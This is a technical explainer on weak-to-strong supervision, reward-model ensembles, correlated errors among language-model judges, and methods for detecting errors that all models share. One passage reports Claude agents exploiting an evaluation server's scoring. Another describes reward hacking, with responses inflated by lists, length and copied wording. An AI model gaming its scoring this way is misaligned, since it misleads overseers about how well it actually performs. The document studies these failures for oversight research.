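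student: 1 + (η₂ − η₁)² × m

where b is the number of background features the supervisor uses and m measures how strongly the typical and unusual examples differ. When η₁ and η₂ are equal, the student's last term disappears and it always does better than its supervisor.

With b = 2, m = 50 and η₁ = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 3.5 units. The student's error is 1 unit if 40% of its examples are unusual too, but 5.5 if only 10% are. In the second case, more data labelled by the same supervisor cannot bring the student's error below the supervisor's.

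Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real image models on four datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, mostly shows birds against a matching background of land or water. When the supervisor had trained on the original unbalanced images, students outperformed it if their own images were equally unbalanced. The improvement shrank as the researchers balanced the students' set by adding more of the rarer images, which the supervisor tends to get wrong.

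Their remedy is to retrain the student on only those examples where it is most confident, with a loss that gives less weight to labels it finds implausible:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss, −ln p. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, but with q = 0.7 it is about 1.4, so a single bad label has less influence.

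Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with an average relative improvement of 4% to 12% across the four datasets. For the group of images with the lowest accuracy, the average relative improvement was 4% to 21% on the three datasets that had such a group. The method doesn't require anyone to mark which images are unusual.

When the supervisor was biased and the images were balanced, the examples the student was confident about included fewer unusual images. So the remedy works partly by dropping images that the supervisor tends to mislabel, and it can drop them only if the student is unsure about them. A student that has firmly learned to label hairless cats as dogs would keep those examples and train on them again.

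The same loss did not improve Burns and colleagues' results on language tasks. They also tried keeping only the examples the *supervisor* was most confident about, but this helped only when its labels were very poor, around 60% accurate.

### Why larger models sometimes copy less and sometimes more

In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Among Northcutt and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, however, larger models tended to repeat more of the annotators' mistakes. The way those test images were chosen may partly explain that trend, but both findings can be right.

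Suppose a training set has n photographs of hairless cats and a share ρ of them carry the label "dog". Suppose also that the student's pretraining counts for as much as k correctly labelled photographs. The student then learns to answer "dog" only if the wrong labels outweigh everything on the other side:

ρn > (1 − ρ)n + k, which means n > k / (2ρ − 1)

With k = 100 and ρ = 0.9, a student must be trained on more than 125 photographs before it answers "dog", so it answers "cat" after 50 and "dog" after 500.

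A smaller model might be unable to distinguish the 500 hairless cats from 500 short-haired cats that are all labelled correctly. It would then see 1,000 similar photographs, 450 of them labelled "dog". Since ρ is now 0.45, the model never learns the mistake, however much data of this kind it gets.

This is a crude picture of training, but it shows how greater size can make a model reproduce either more or fewer of the labelling errors. A larger model usually knows more beforehand, which raises k, but it can also pick out narrower groups of inputs, which can raise ρ. As the number of labels grows, prior knowledge matters less and the ability to pick out the mislabelled group matters more.

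The experiments differ in the ways this would suggest. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their models for a few passes over limited data, which they think may partly explain why the students had trouble fitting the errors. ImageNet classifiers train on more than a million labelled photographs, usually over many passes.

A small language model's errors also differ in kind from those of human annotators. The small model's errors come from its own limited features, which a larger model may not share, and earlier studies had found that models struggle to match another model's predictions even when they have the capacity. Annotators' errors often follow something visible, such as the "image not available" pages in RVL-CDIP. When Burns and colleagues gave their own models wrong labels on the longest questions, the models began copying the errors much sooner, so pretraining doesn't protect a language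 model from every kind of error.

Pretraining also differed. The GPT-4 models had probably read many similar questions with answers before they saw any of the supervisor's labels, whereas a standard ImageNet classifier learns what the classes mean from the labels themselves. Consistent with this, multimodal models, which had learned about objects elsewhere, did better on wrongly labelled ImageNet pictures.

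The amount of data and how easily a model can learn the errors probably matter most, because general pretraining on other documents did not by itself stop LayoutLMv3 from repeating most of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP.

### Newer models and human supervisors

Later experiments with other language models found the same copying. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested three series of models on two mathematics benchmarks and found that the strong models overfitted to their supervisors' wrong answers. Filtering out wrong labels could lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. A two-stage method that improved both the labels and the questions raised the PGR, to as much as 100% for some models.

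Other methods use only some of the supervisor's labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer by itself, and used the model's own answers as labels for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct, and trains the student only on the labels that seem trustworthy. Both methods need a predictor that is accurate on the kinds of questions the supervisor gets wrong.

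The largest reported improvement comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which used a small Qwen model to supervise a newer and larger one. Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (PGR). A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across the agents, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

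According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents could send their results to an evaluation server, so they could keep whatever raised the score. Anthropic reported that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production". A PGR of 97% on one pair of models is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work with another supervisor, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against clean labels many times, but they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

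The weak supervisor in all these experiments is a model. Burns and colleagues suggested checking the results with people, for example by having third-grade pupils label data for the strongest models. Ordinary datasets offer a rough comparison because people labelled them. Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier reached about 95.7% accuracy when trained on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, of which 60% are correct. That is a PGR of 89%, even with a perfect model as the ceiling.

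The CIFAR-10N annotators, however, mostly made scattered, careless mistakes, and could have recognised the objects if they had looked longer. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves will make mistakes that more time wouldn't fix. Those mistakes are likely to depend on the question, as a small model's do.

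## What agreement is worth when models share their labels

Comparing models trained on the same labels should expose mistakes that come from chance in training, such as a network's random starting values, but not mistakes the models learned from the labels. The value of their agreement therefore depends on how many of their mistakes come from each source.

### Reward models trained on the same comparisons

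Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models that were small even then. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the sample of text it was trained on. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same labels, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models of each size per task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

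The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, because the labels did not determine the choice, which depended instead on the random seed.

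An ensemble can use this kind of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues scored several summaries with five reward models and picked the one with the highest average score. They then used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary was better than one from the same summariser without selection.

| Summaries chosen by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
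| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same preference labels as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels. The ensembles still did better than single reward models. But when the reward models were used for reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's verdicts showed more reward hacking than the first judge's had, which meant the first judge had overrated the resulting assistants.

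### Exploits the ensemble missed

Reinforcement learning also changed the style of the responses in ways that earned a high reward without making the responses better. Using five reward models with different pretraining did not prevent this, because all five scored these responses highly.

| Feature of the responses | In the labelled comparisons | After training against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
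| Assistant's answers that contain a list | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
| Length of Reddit summaries | Preferred ones slightly longer | Doubled |
| Overlap with the wording of the post | Slightly greater in preferred ones | Doubled |

On the third task, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and quickly removed most of their specific numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

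The raters' labels can't fully explain these exploits. Models trained on the same labels can also share errors that no rater made. Lists, for example, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters had shown no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the assistant towards responses unlike those in the labelled data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The labels did slightly favour length and copying. That preference may have been reasonable among ordinary summaries, but optimisation took it far beyond anything the raters had judged.

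A developer can check whether training has amplified a labelling error by measuring how well the same feature predicts the raters' choices and the models' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for four reward models trained on one preference dataset. If a feature strongly predicts the models' choices but only weakly predicts the raters', training has probably amplified its influence.

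### What a larger ensemble converges to

Averaging reward models can't remove a bias they all share, but enlarging the ensemble does change what the assistant learns. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the ensemble grows, an assistant trained on it performs more like one trained on the average score of infinitely many reward models produced by the same training process. Their upper bound on the difference in performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so using four times as many models halves the bound. If the infinite average is biased, the assistant ends up with the behaviour that average favours.

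In the earlier example, one reply agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. Suppose reward models from different training runs score the agreeing reply 0.41 higher on average, with single runs ranging from −0.2 to 1.0. Under strong optimisation (β = 5), an assistant that starts out equally likely to give either reply could end up agreeing anywhere from 27% to 99% of the time, depending on which reward model it is trained on. A very large ensemble would make the result more predictable, but the assistant would still give the wrong reply about 88% of the time.

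Raters' biases can also be split into a shared part and an individual part. Suppose three raters add one, two and three points, respectively, to their scores for warm replies. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), a model that has no information about who supplied each label can learn the two-point average as part of its reward, but it can't represent each rater's difference from that average.

How much an ensemble helps depends on the correlation ρ between its members' errors. If J judges have equally large errors, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this number of independent judges would:

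effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them worth only 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these unanimous errors came from overusing the label "contradiction".

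### The same wrong answer from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models from different companies fail in more varied ways, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had missed and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

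| | Helm (71 models) | Hugging Face (349 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average over pairs | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten.

Shared labelling errors make agreement between models less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on a third of those, so about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, about 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong. That is about four times the rate for independent errors,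 but still far below each model's 20% error rate.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would be expected to choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong. The figure is about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only two percentage points.

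Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also uses how much probability the models give each option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models' answers match if each model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would produce. If both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 and there are three wrong options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would give a similarity of 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is the maximum.

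The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, but only slightly with the difficulty of the questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason that more accurate models are more similar.

Newer models still choose the same wrong answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure has no baseline for chance agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm.

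A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, even though it weighted the weakest model the same as the best, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, and counting votes could not identify which one.

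Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

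With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. If every model accepted 20% of false claims, that difference would lower the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%, because both would accept 4% even if their errors were uncorrelated. The share actually fell from 9.8% to 8.9% between same-family and different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

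### Judges and supervisors that resemble the student

When one model grades another's answers, shared errors raise the grade. Kim and colleagues treated a judge's own answers as the answer key, so any wrong answer both models gave counted as correct. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The correlation between a model's mark and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. This was partly because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the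 multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Judges on a panel can share such errors. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requirements that every tested model had failed to meet. The correct verdict was always "failed", so judges could agree above chance only by wrongly passing the same requirements. On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, the largest judges from five model families had an agreement score of 0.308, where 0 is chance. Some of these wrong passes remained after a majority vote.

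Similarity also matters when a weak model labels data for a strong one. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, and measured how similar each weak supervisor and strong student were beforehand. The more similar they were, the less training improved the student's accuracy (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so much of the original correlation reflected that gap.

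A supervisor with different strengths can teach a student something new. Students trained on a supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on clean labels got wrong. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student can't provide this benefit, and its labels reinforce those mistakes.

### Other causes of shared errors

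These comparisons show that models share errors, but not that the models learned those errors from the same labels. In some cases, what looks like a shared error may be a mistake in the standard used to grade the models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1 will have an error correlation of 0.75. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes.

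Wrong answer keys have the same effect. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that random error in the answer key looks exactly like an error all the judges share. If independent judges and the answer key all have errors of the same size, the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5.

Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models seem more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and two models both give the true answer to all of these, so they agree but are marked wrong. If both also miss the same 3% of the other questions and choose wrong options at random, they agree on 67% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two weaker models that both miss the same 27% of the other questions, the figure is only 40%, although neither pair has any real tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

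Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the agreement, though. A program can check whether a response meets the IFEval requirements, yet the judges still passed the same failing responses. Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of 0.28 to 0.36 on a collection of simple statements with almost no labelling errors.

The questions themselves cause some shared errors. Among the hardest items in the Colombian law test, two asked about a resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one concerned a court ruling from after the models' training. When the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", models also tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead.

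The order of the answer options can also affect which questions models get wrong. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the errors followed the letter rather than the question.

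Models can also have a common origin. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. On Hugging Face, models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong option about eight percentage points more often, after the researchers allowed for accuracy, size and developer.

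### Which comparisons isolate the labels

To attribute a shared error to the labels, researchers need to change the labels and keep everything else the same, which most of the comparisons don't do.

| Study | What the models share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Labels, source of pretraining text, architecture | Random seeds |
| Gorbett and colleagues, in a control test | Source of the labelled examples | The particular examples each classifier learns from |
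| Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, Manrique and colleagues | Unknown amounts of text, labels and design | Developer, size and much else |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompts, replies, starting model | Labels |

Eisenstein and colleagues kept the labels fixed, so their experiment shows which errors persist when the seed changes. But the reward models also had the same architecture and were trained on text from the same source, and either of these could have led them to extrapolate in the same way.

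In the control test, Gorbett and colleagues trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate halves of the data. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of classifier and barely changed for the other, and the share of false claims that both accepted stayed the same. The shared errors therefore did not come only from learning from the same examples. But a consistent labelling habit would appear in both halves, so this test can't rule it out as a cause.

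*From Architecture to Output* (2026) changes the architecture while keeping the training data fixed. Removing attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, made the models less likely to adopt misleading claims from the prompt. It did not change how often they failed to recall facts. This suggests that recall errors don't depend on that part of the architecture, but equal failure rates don't prove that the models missed the same facts.

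There is even less evidence about the effect of labels on models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Example answers and preference labels could explain this, but so could distillation, since one model may have written the example answers for another.

Blank and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 3 is much clearer evidence, because only the labels differed between the two runs. A similar test for shared errors would train several base models on several independently made sets of labels. Researchers could then compare how often two models give the same wrong answer when they share only the labels, only the base model, both or neither.

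### What disagreement still catches

Disagreement between models is best at revealing errors that vary between training runs. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, a single reward model gave a high score to an off-topic reply, and the rest of the ensemble corrected the score. Such errors are common even with identical training data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten small scoring layers trained on top of one language model with the same comparisons gave substantially different scores to the same response. Some of that variation may be harmless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each layer can add its own constant to all of its scores.

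Combining judges can help even when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. Averaging all five led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for the individual models. More elaborate weightings were not reliably better.

The amount of disagreement among judges is a poor guide to how wrong their average is. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and each judge has an error variance of 5. In the first panel, 4 of that comes from an error all the judges share and 1 from each judge's own independent error. In the second, all 5 comes from independent errors. The judges in the first panel disagree less, but their average has an error variance of 4.2, compared with 1 in the second.

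| | Mostly shared errors | Only independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (average variance between the judges' scores) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Error variance of the panel's average | 4.2 | 1 |

The second panel has five times as much disagreement, but its average is far more accurate. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate panel.

Models trained on small datasets also disagree in useful ways. If the training set has only a few hairless cats, some runs may learn the supervisor's mistake while others still answer "cat", and this disagreement will draw attention to the photographs. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor can remove the disagreement, because nearly every run will then learn the mistake.

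## Checks that can expose a mistake all the models share

If every supervisor mislabels hairless cats the same way, no analysis of the photographs, the labels and the trained models' predictions can reveal the mistake. A useful check has to add information from another source, such as more reliable answers, raters with different habits, logic, or models trained on other data.

### Clean labels for a random sample

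The most direct check is to pick at random some answers on which all the models agree, and have someone establish the correct answer to each. If a share r of the unanimous answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong. With no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks. If the 300 answers contained three errors, the limit would be about 2.6%.

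Frequent shared errors show up in much smaller samples. In the earlier example of five models trained on a careful supervisor's labels, about 6% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A sample of 50 of those answers would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample of 300 would include about 18 errors, nearly all of them on hairless cats, and the developer could then recheck every hairless cat in the dataset.

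*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared nine language models' answers with clean labels, each set by the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

A low overall error rate can hide a rare type of input that the models always get wrong, so a developer who suspects there is one should sample those inputs separately. Checking only the answers the models are unsure about saves effort but is risky, because models can be very confident in a mistake they learned from consistent labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests a safer design that groups answers by the model's confidence and then samples within each group.

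The calculation is also valid only if the checker recognises every error. If the checker notices only a share s of them, the limit rises to about 3/(n × s). In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators approved 70% of a trained model's wrong answers, so they noticed only 30%. If people like them found no errors in 300 answers, the true rate could still be above 3%. A checker who shares the supervisors' misconception notices none of the resulting errors, however large the sample. Developers can estimate s by planting known errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those people make naturally.

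The checker may also follow the same instructions as the supervisor. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, has mostly automatic labels. Its creators labelled 300 claims by hand, and the automatic labels matched 90.3% of the human ones. The creators acknowledge that this agreement can't rule out a bias common to the models and the guidelines, because the human labellers followed the guidelines too.

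### More raters and the Dawid-Skene model

When clean labels are unavailable, developers often collect several ordinary labels for each item. A method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates the raters' accuracy from these labels alone. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, it gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that rater assigns each label to items of each true class. If π_c is the share of items in class c, and C₁[c][k] is the probability that rater 1 gives label k to an item of class c, then

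probability of an item's labels = the sum over all classes c of π_c × C₁[c][k₁] × C₂[c][k₂] × C₃[c][k₃]

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the three raters' labels. The method looks for the shares and confusion matrices that make all the observed labels most probable, which *AGORA* (2026) describes as a maximum-likelihood fit. In practice, the calculation usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting each rater's errors against it. It then re-estimates the true answers with more weight on the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

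This works well if the raters make different mistakes. Even a rater who labels 60% of wolves "husky" but never labels a husky "wolf" can be useful, because that rater's "wolf" labels are always right.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that, among items of the same class, one rater's errors are independent of another's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 1,000 photographs. Ana and Ben think hairless cats are dogs, while Chloe knows they are cats.

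| Photographs | Number | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 500 | dog | dog | dog |
| Ordinary cats | 400 | cat | cat | cat |
| Hairless cats | 100 | dog | dog | cat |

The majority vote gives 600 dogs and 400 cats. Ana and Ben match it perfectly, while Chloe appears to mislabel 100 of the 600 "dogs", or 17%. In the next step, Ana and Ben therefore outweigh Chloe on every hairless cat, so the result stays the same and the calculation stops. Chloe gets the worst score even though she is the only accurate rater. This solution also fits the labels perfectly, so neither a better algorithm nor more photographs would change it.

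On the main dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid-Skene labelled 70.7% of items correctly and a majority vote 72.0%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene was between 0.1 points less accurate and 0.8 points more accurate than the vote. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid-Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models accept the same false claim. For claims about film reviews, the true rate exceeded the estimated limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that model judges may share training data, model families and evaluation conventions, so their errors can be related even if each judge is accurate.

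A developer can allow for a shared bias when calculating how likely a label is to be correct, as Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) do in *JABER*. Suppose a rater has preferred the longer of two responses, and the label has a 70% chance of being correct. Unbiased reviewers would confirm 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, two confirmations raise the chance that the label is correct to 97%. But suppose there is an even chance that all the reviewers like long responses so much that they would confirm this label whether or not it is correct. Two confirmations then raise the chance to only 79%. Ten confirmations leave it at 72%, because that many in a row are much more likely if the reviewers are biased.

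These numbers are invented, but the method follows the same reasoning. After each review, it decides whether to accept the label, ask for another review, collect a fresh label or pay for a more reliable arbitrator. Under strong shared bias, it reduced the combined cost of checking and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. However, it must be given the possible biases and their strengths, so someone must already suspect, for example, that raters favour long responses.

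*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines different kinds of labeller to assess steps in biological reasoning. Language models judge each step directly. Other models complete the reasoning from that step several times, and the share of attempts that reach the known final answer is another label. The known answer adds outside information that more judges of the same kind would not provide.

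Chan and colleagues treat a label as most reliable when the labellers agree both on that step and on similar steps. This filters out isolated mistakes, but it could rate a systematic mistake as most reliable, because labellers who all misjudge the same kind of step will agree on the similar steps too.

### Raters with different knowledge

The developer would have found the mistake by looking at where Chloe disagreed with the other raters instead of averaging her labels with theirs. This is a reason to choose some raters for their knowledge and to investigate their objections separately.

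More knowledgeable or careful raters can find many more errors. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about eleven times as many assertive responses as their crowd workers did, even though the workers had instructions to look facts up online. Extra information can also change ordinary raters' judgments. Annotators' ratings changed when Sap and colleagues told them a tweet's dialect, but without clean labels the researchers couldn't show which ratings were right.

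Developers can also help raters by showing them a model's argument about an answer, but the argument can mislead them. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to win approval misled evaluators far more often than models trained to be correct. A developer should therefore find out whether a model's training rewarded accuracy or persuasion before showing raters its critiques.

People may also make more varied mistakes than models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine models are equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. But the answer key was the majority view of the same pool of annotators. A mistake that most of them made would count as correct, so the comparison can't measure the errors that people share most widely.

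### Claims that contradict each other

Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors without clean labels, using the fact that a claim and its opposite can't both be true. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. They call it a *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. By the formula given earlier, the rate of false agreement depends on how many false claims each model accepts and how strongly their errors are correlated. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would give a rate of 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 raises the rate to about 2.5%. The rate can't exceed 5%, the share of false claims that the better model accepts.

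Calculating the rate of false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. To avoid needing this, Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim. A developer can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs that both models accept in full is called the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

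Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6% and the true rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, so its answers were wrong but consistent.

Consistent errors go undetected because they look like correct answers. A model that wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" for a pair gives the same pattern of answers as a model that correctly does so for a pair where "larger" is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the best possible lower limit without labels or further assumptions. The only upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

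The researchers read the models' verdicts both from the probability of "Yes" in the output and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor revealed on three of the datasets. The task in BoolQ is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, in RTE to judge whether one statement follows from another, and in IMDB to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

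| How the verdicts were read | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, with the usual threshold | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Output, adjusted to say yes as often as the probes | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probe trained on one claim from each pair | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Probe trained on both claims | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The figures in the first row are high partly because the models answered yes too often, which produced many contradictions. On two of the datasets, training the probes on both claims made their answers more consistent and hid more of their errors.

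Training on labels can have a similar effect. A student that has learned to label hairless cats as dogs will accept "this is a dog" and reject "this is a cat". So the floor is likely to miss many of the errors that models learn from consistently wrong labels.

Reading internal activity reduced false agreement from 13.3% with adjusted outputs to 9.1% with one type of probe, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

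In the earlier comparison, pairing models from different families lowered false agreement by at most about one percentage point. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair's rate on a few clean labels is much more informative than checking who developed the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false, using the internal activity of both models. It scored 0.82 on held-out claims from the dataset it was trained on (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On datasets it had not seen, it scored between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. For simple factual statements, the top tenth of its ranking contained 78% of the false agreements when it had been trained on similar statements, but only 38% when it had not. For some pairs of models,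 the detector did worse than guessing on a new dataset.

The detector did about as well using only the activity of the better single model. It apparently detected shared errors by the same signs that accompany each model's own errors. A simpler method ranked claims only by how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting them. With the more accurate type of probe, it scored 0.77, and it needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A developer could use this ranking to decide which unanimous answers to check first, but the error rate among those answers would overstate the rate among all unanimous answers, so estimating the overall rate still requires a random sample.

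### Models trained on other data

A model trained on other data is less likely to repeat the errors in a given set of labels. For example, multimodal models that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels were about ten points more accurate on wrongly labelled images than models that had. If several such models give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label is worth rechecking.

When all the models disagree with a label, how suspicious that label is depends on how often the models make the same mistake on correctly labelled questions. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and all three models give the correct answer on 60% of the mislabelled questions.

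| How often all three give the same wrong answer when the label is right | Chance that a label they jointly reject is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 2% | 61% |
| 10% | 24% |

The first row is roughly what independent errors would produce on four-option questions if each model were wrong 20% of the time.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. Six of these questions turned out to have a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

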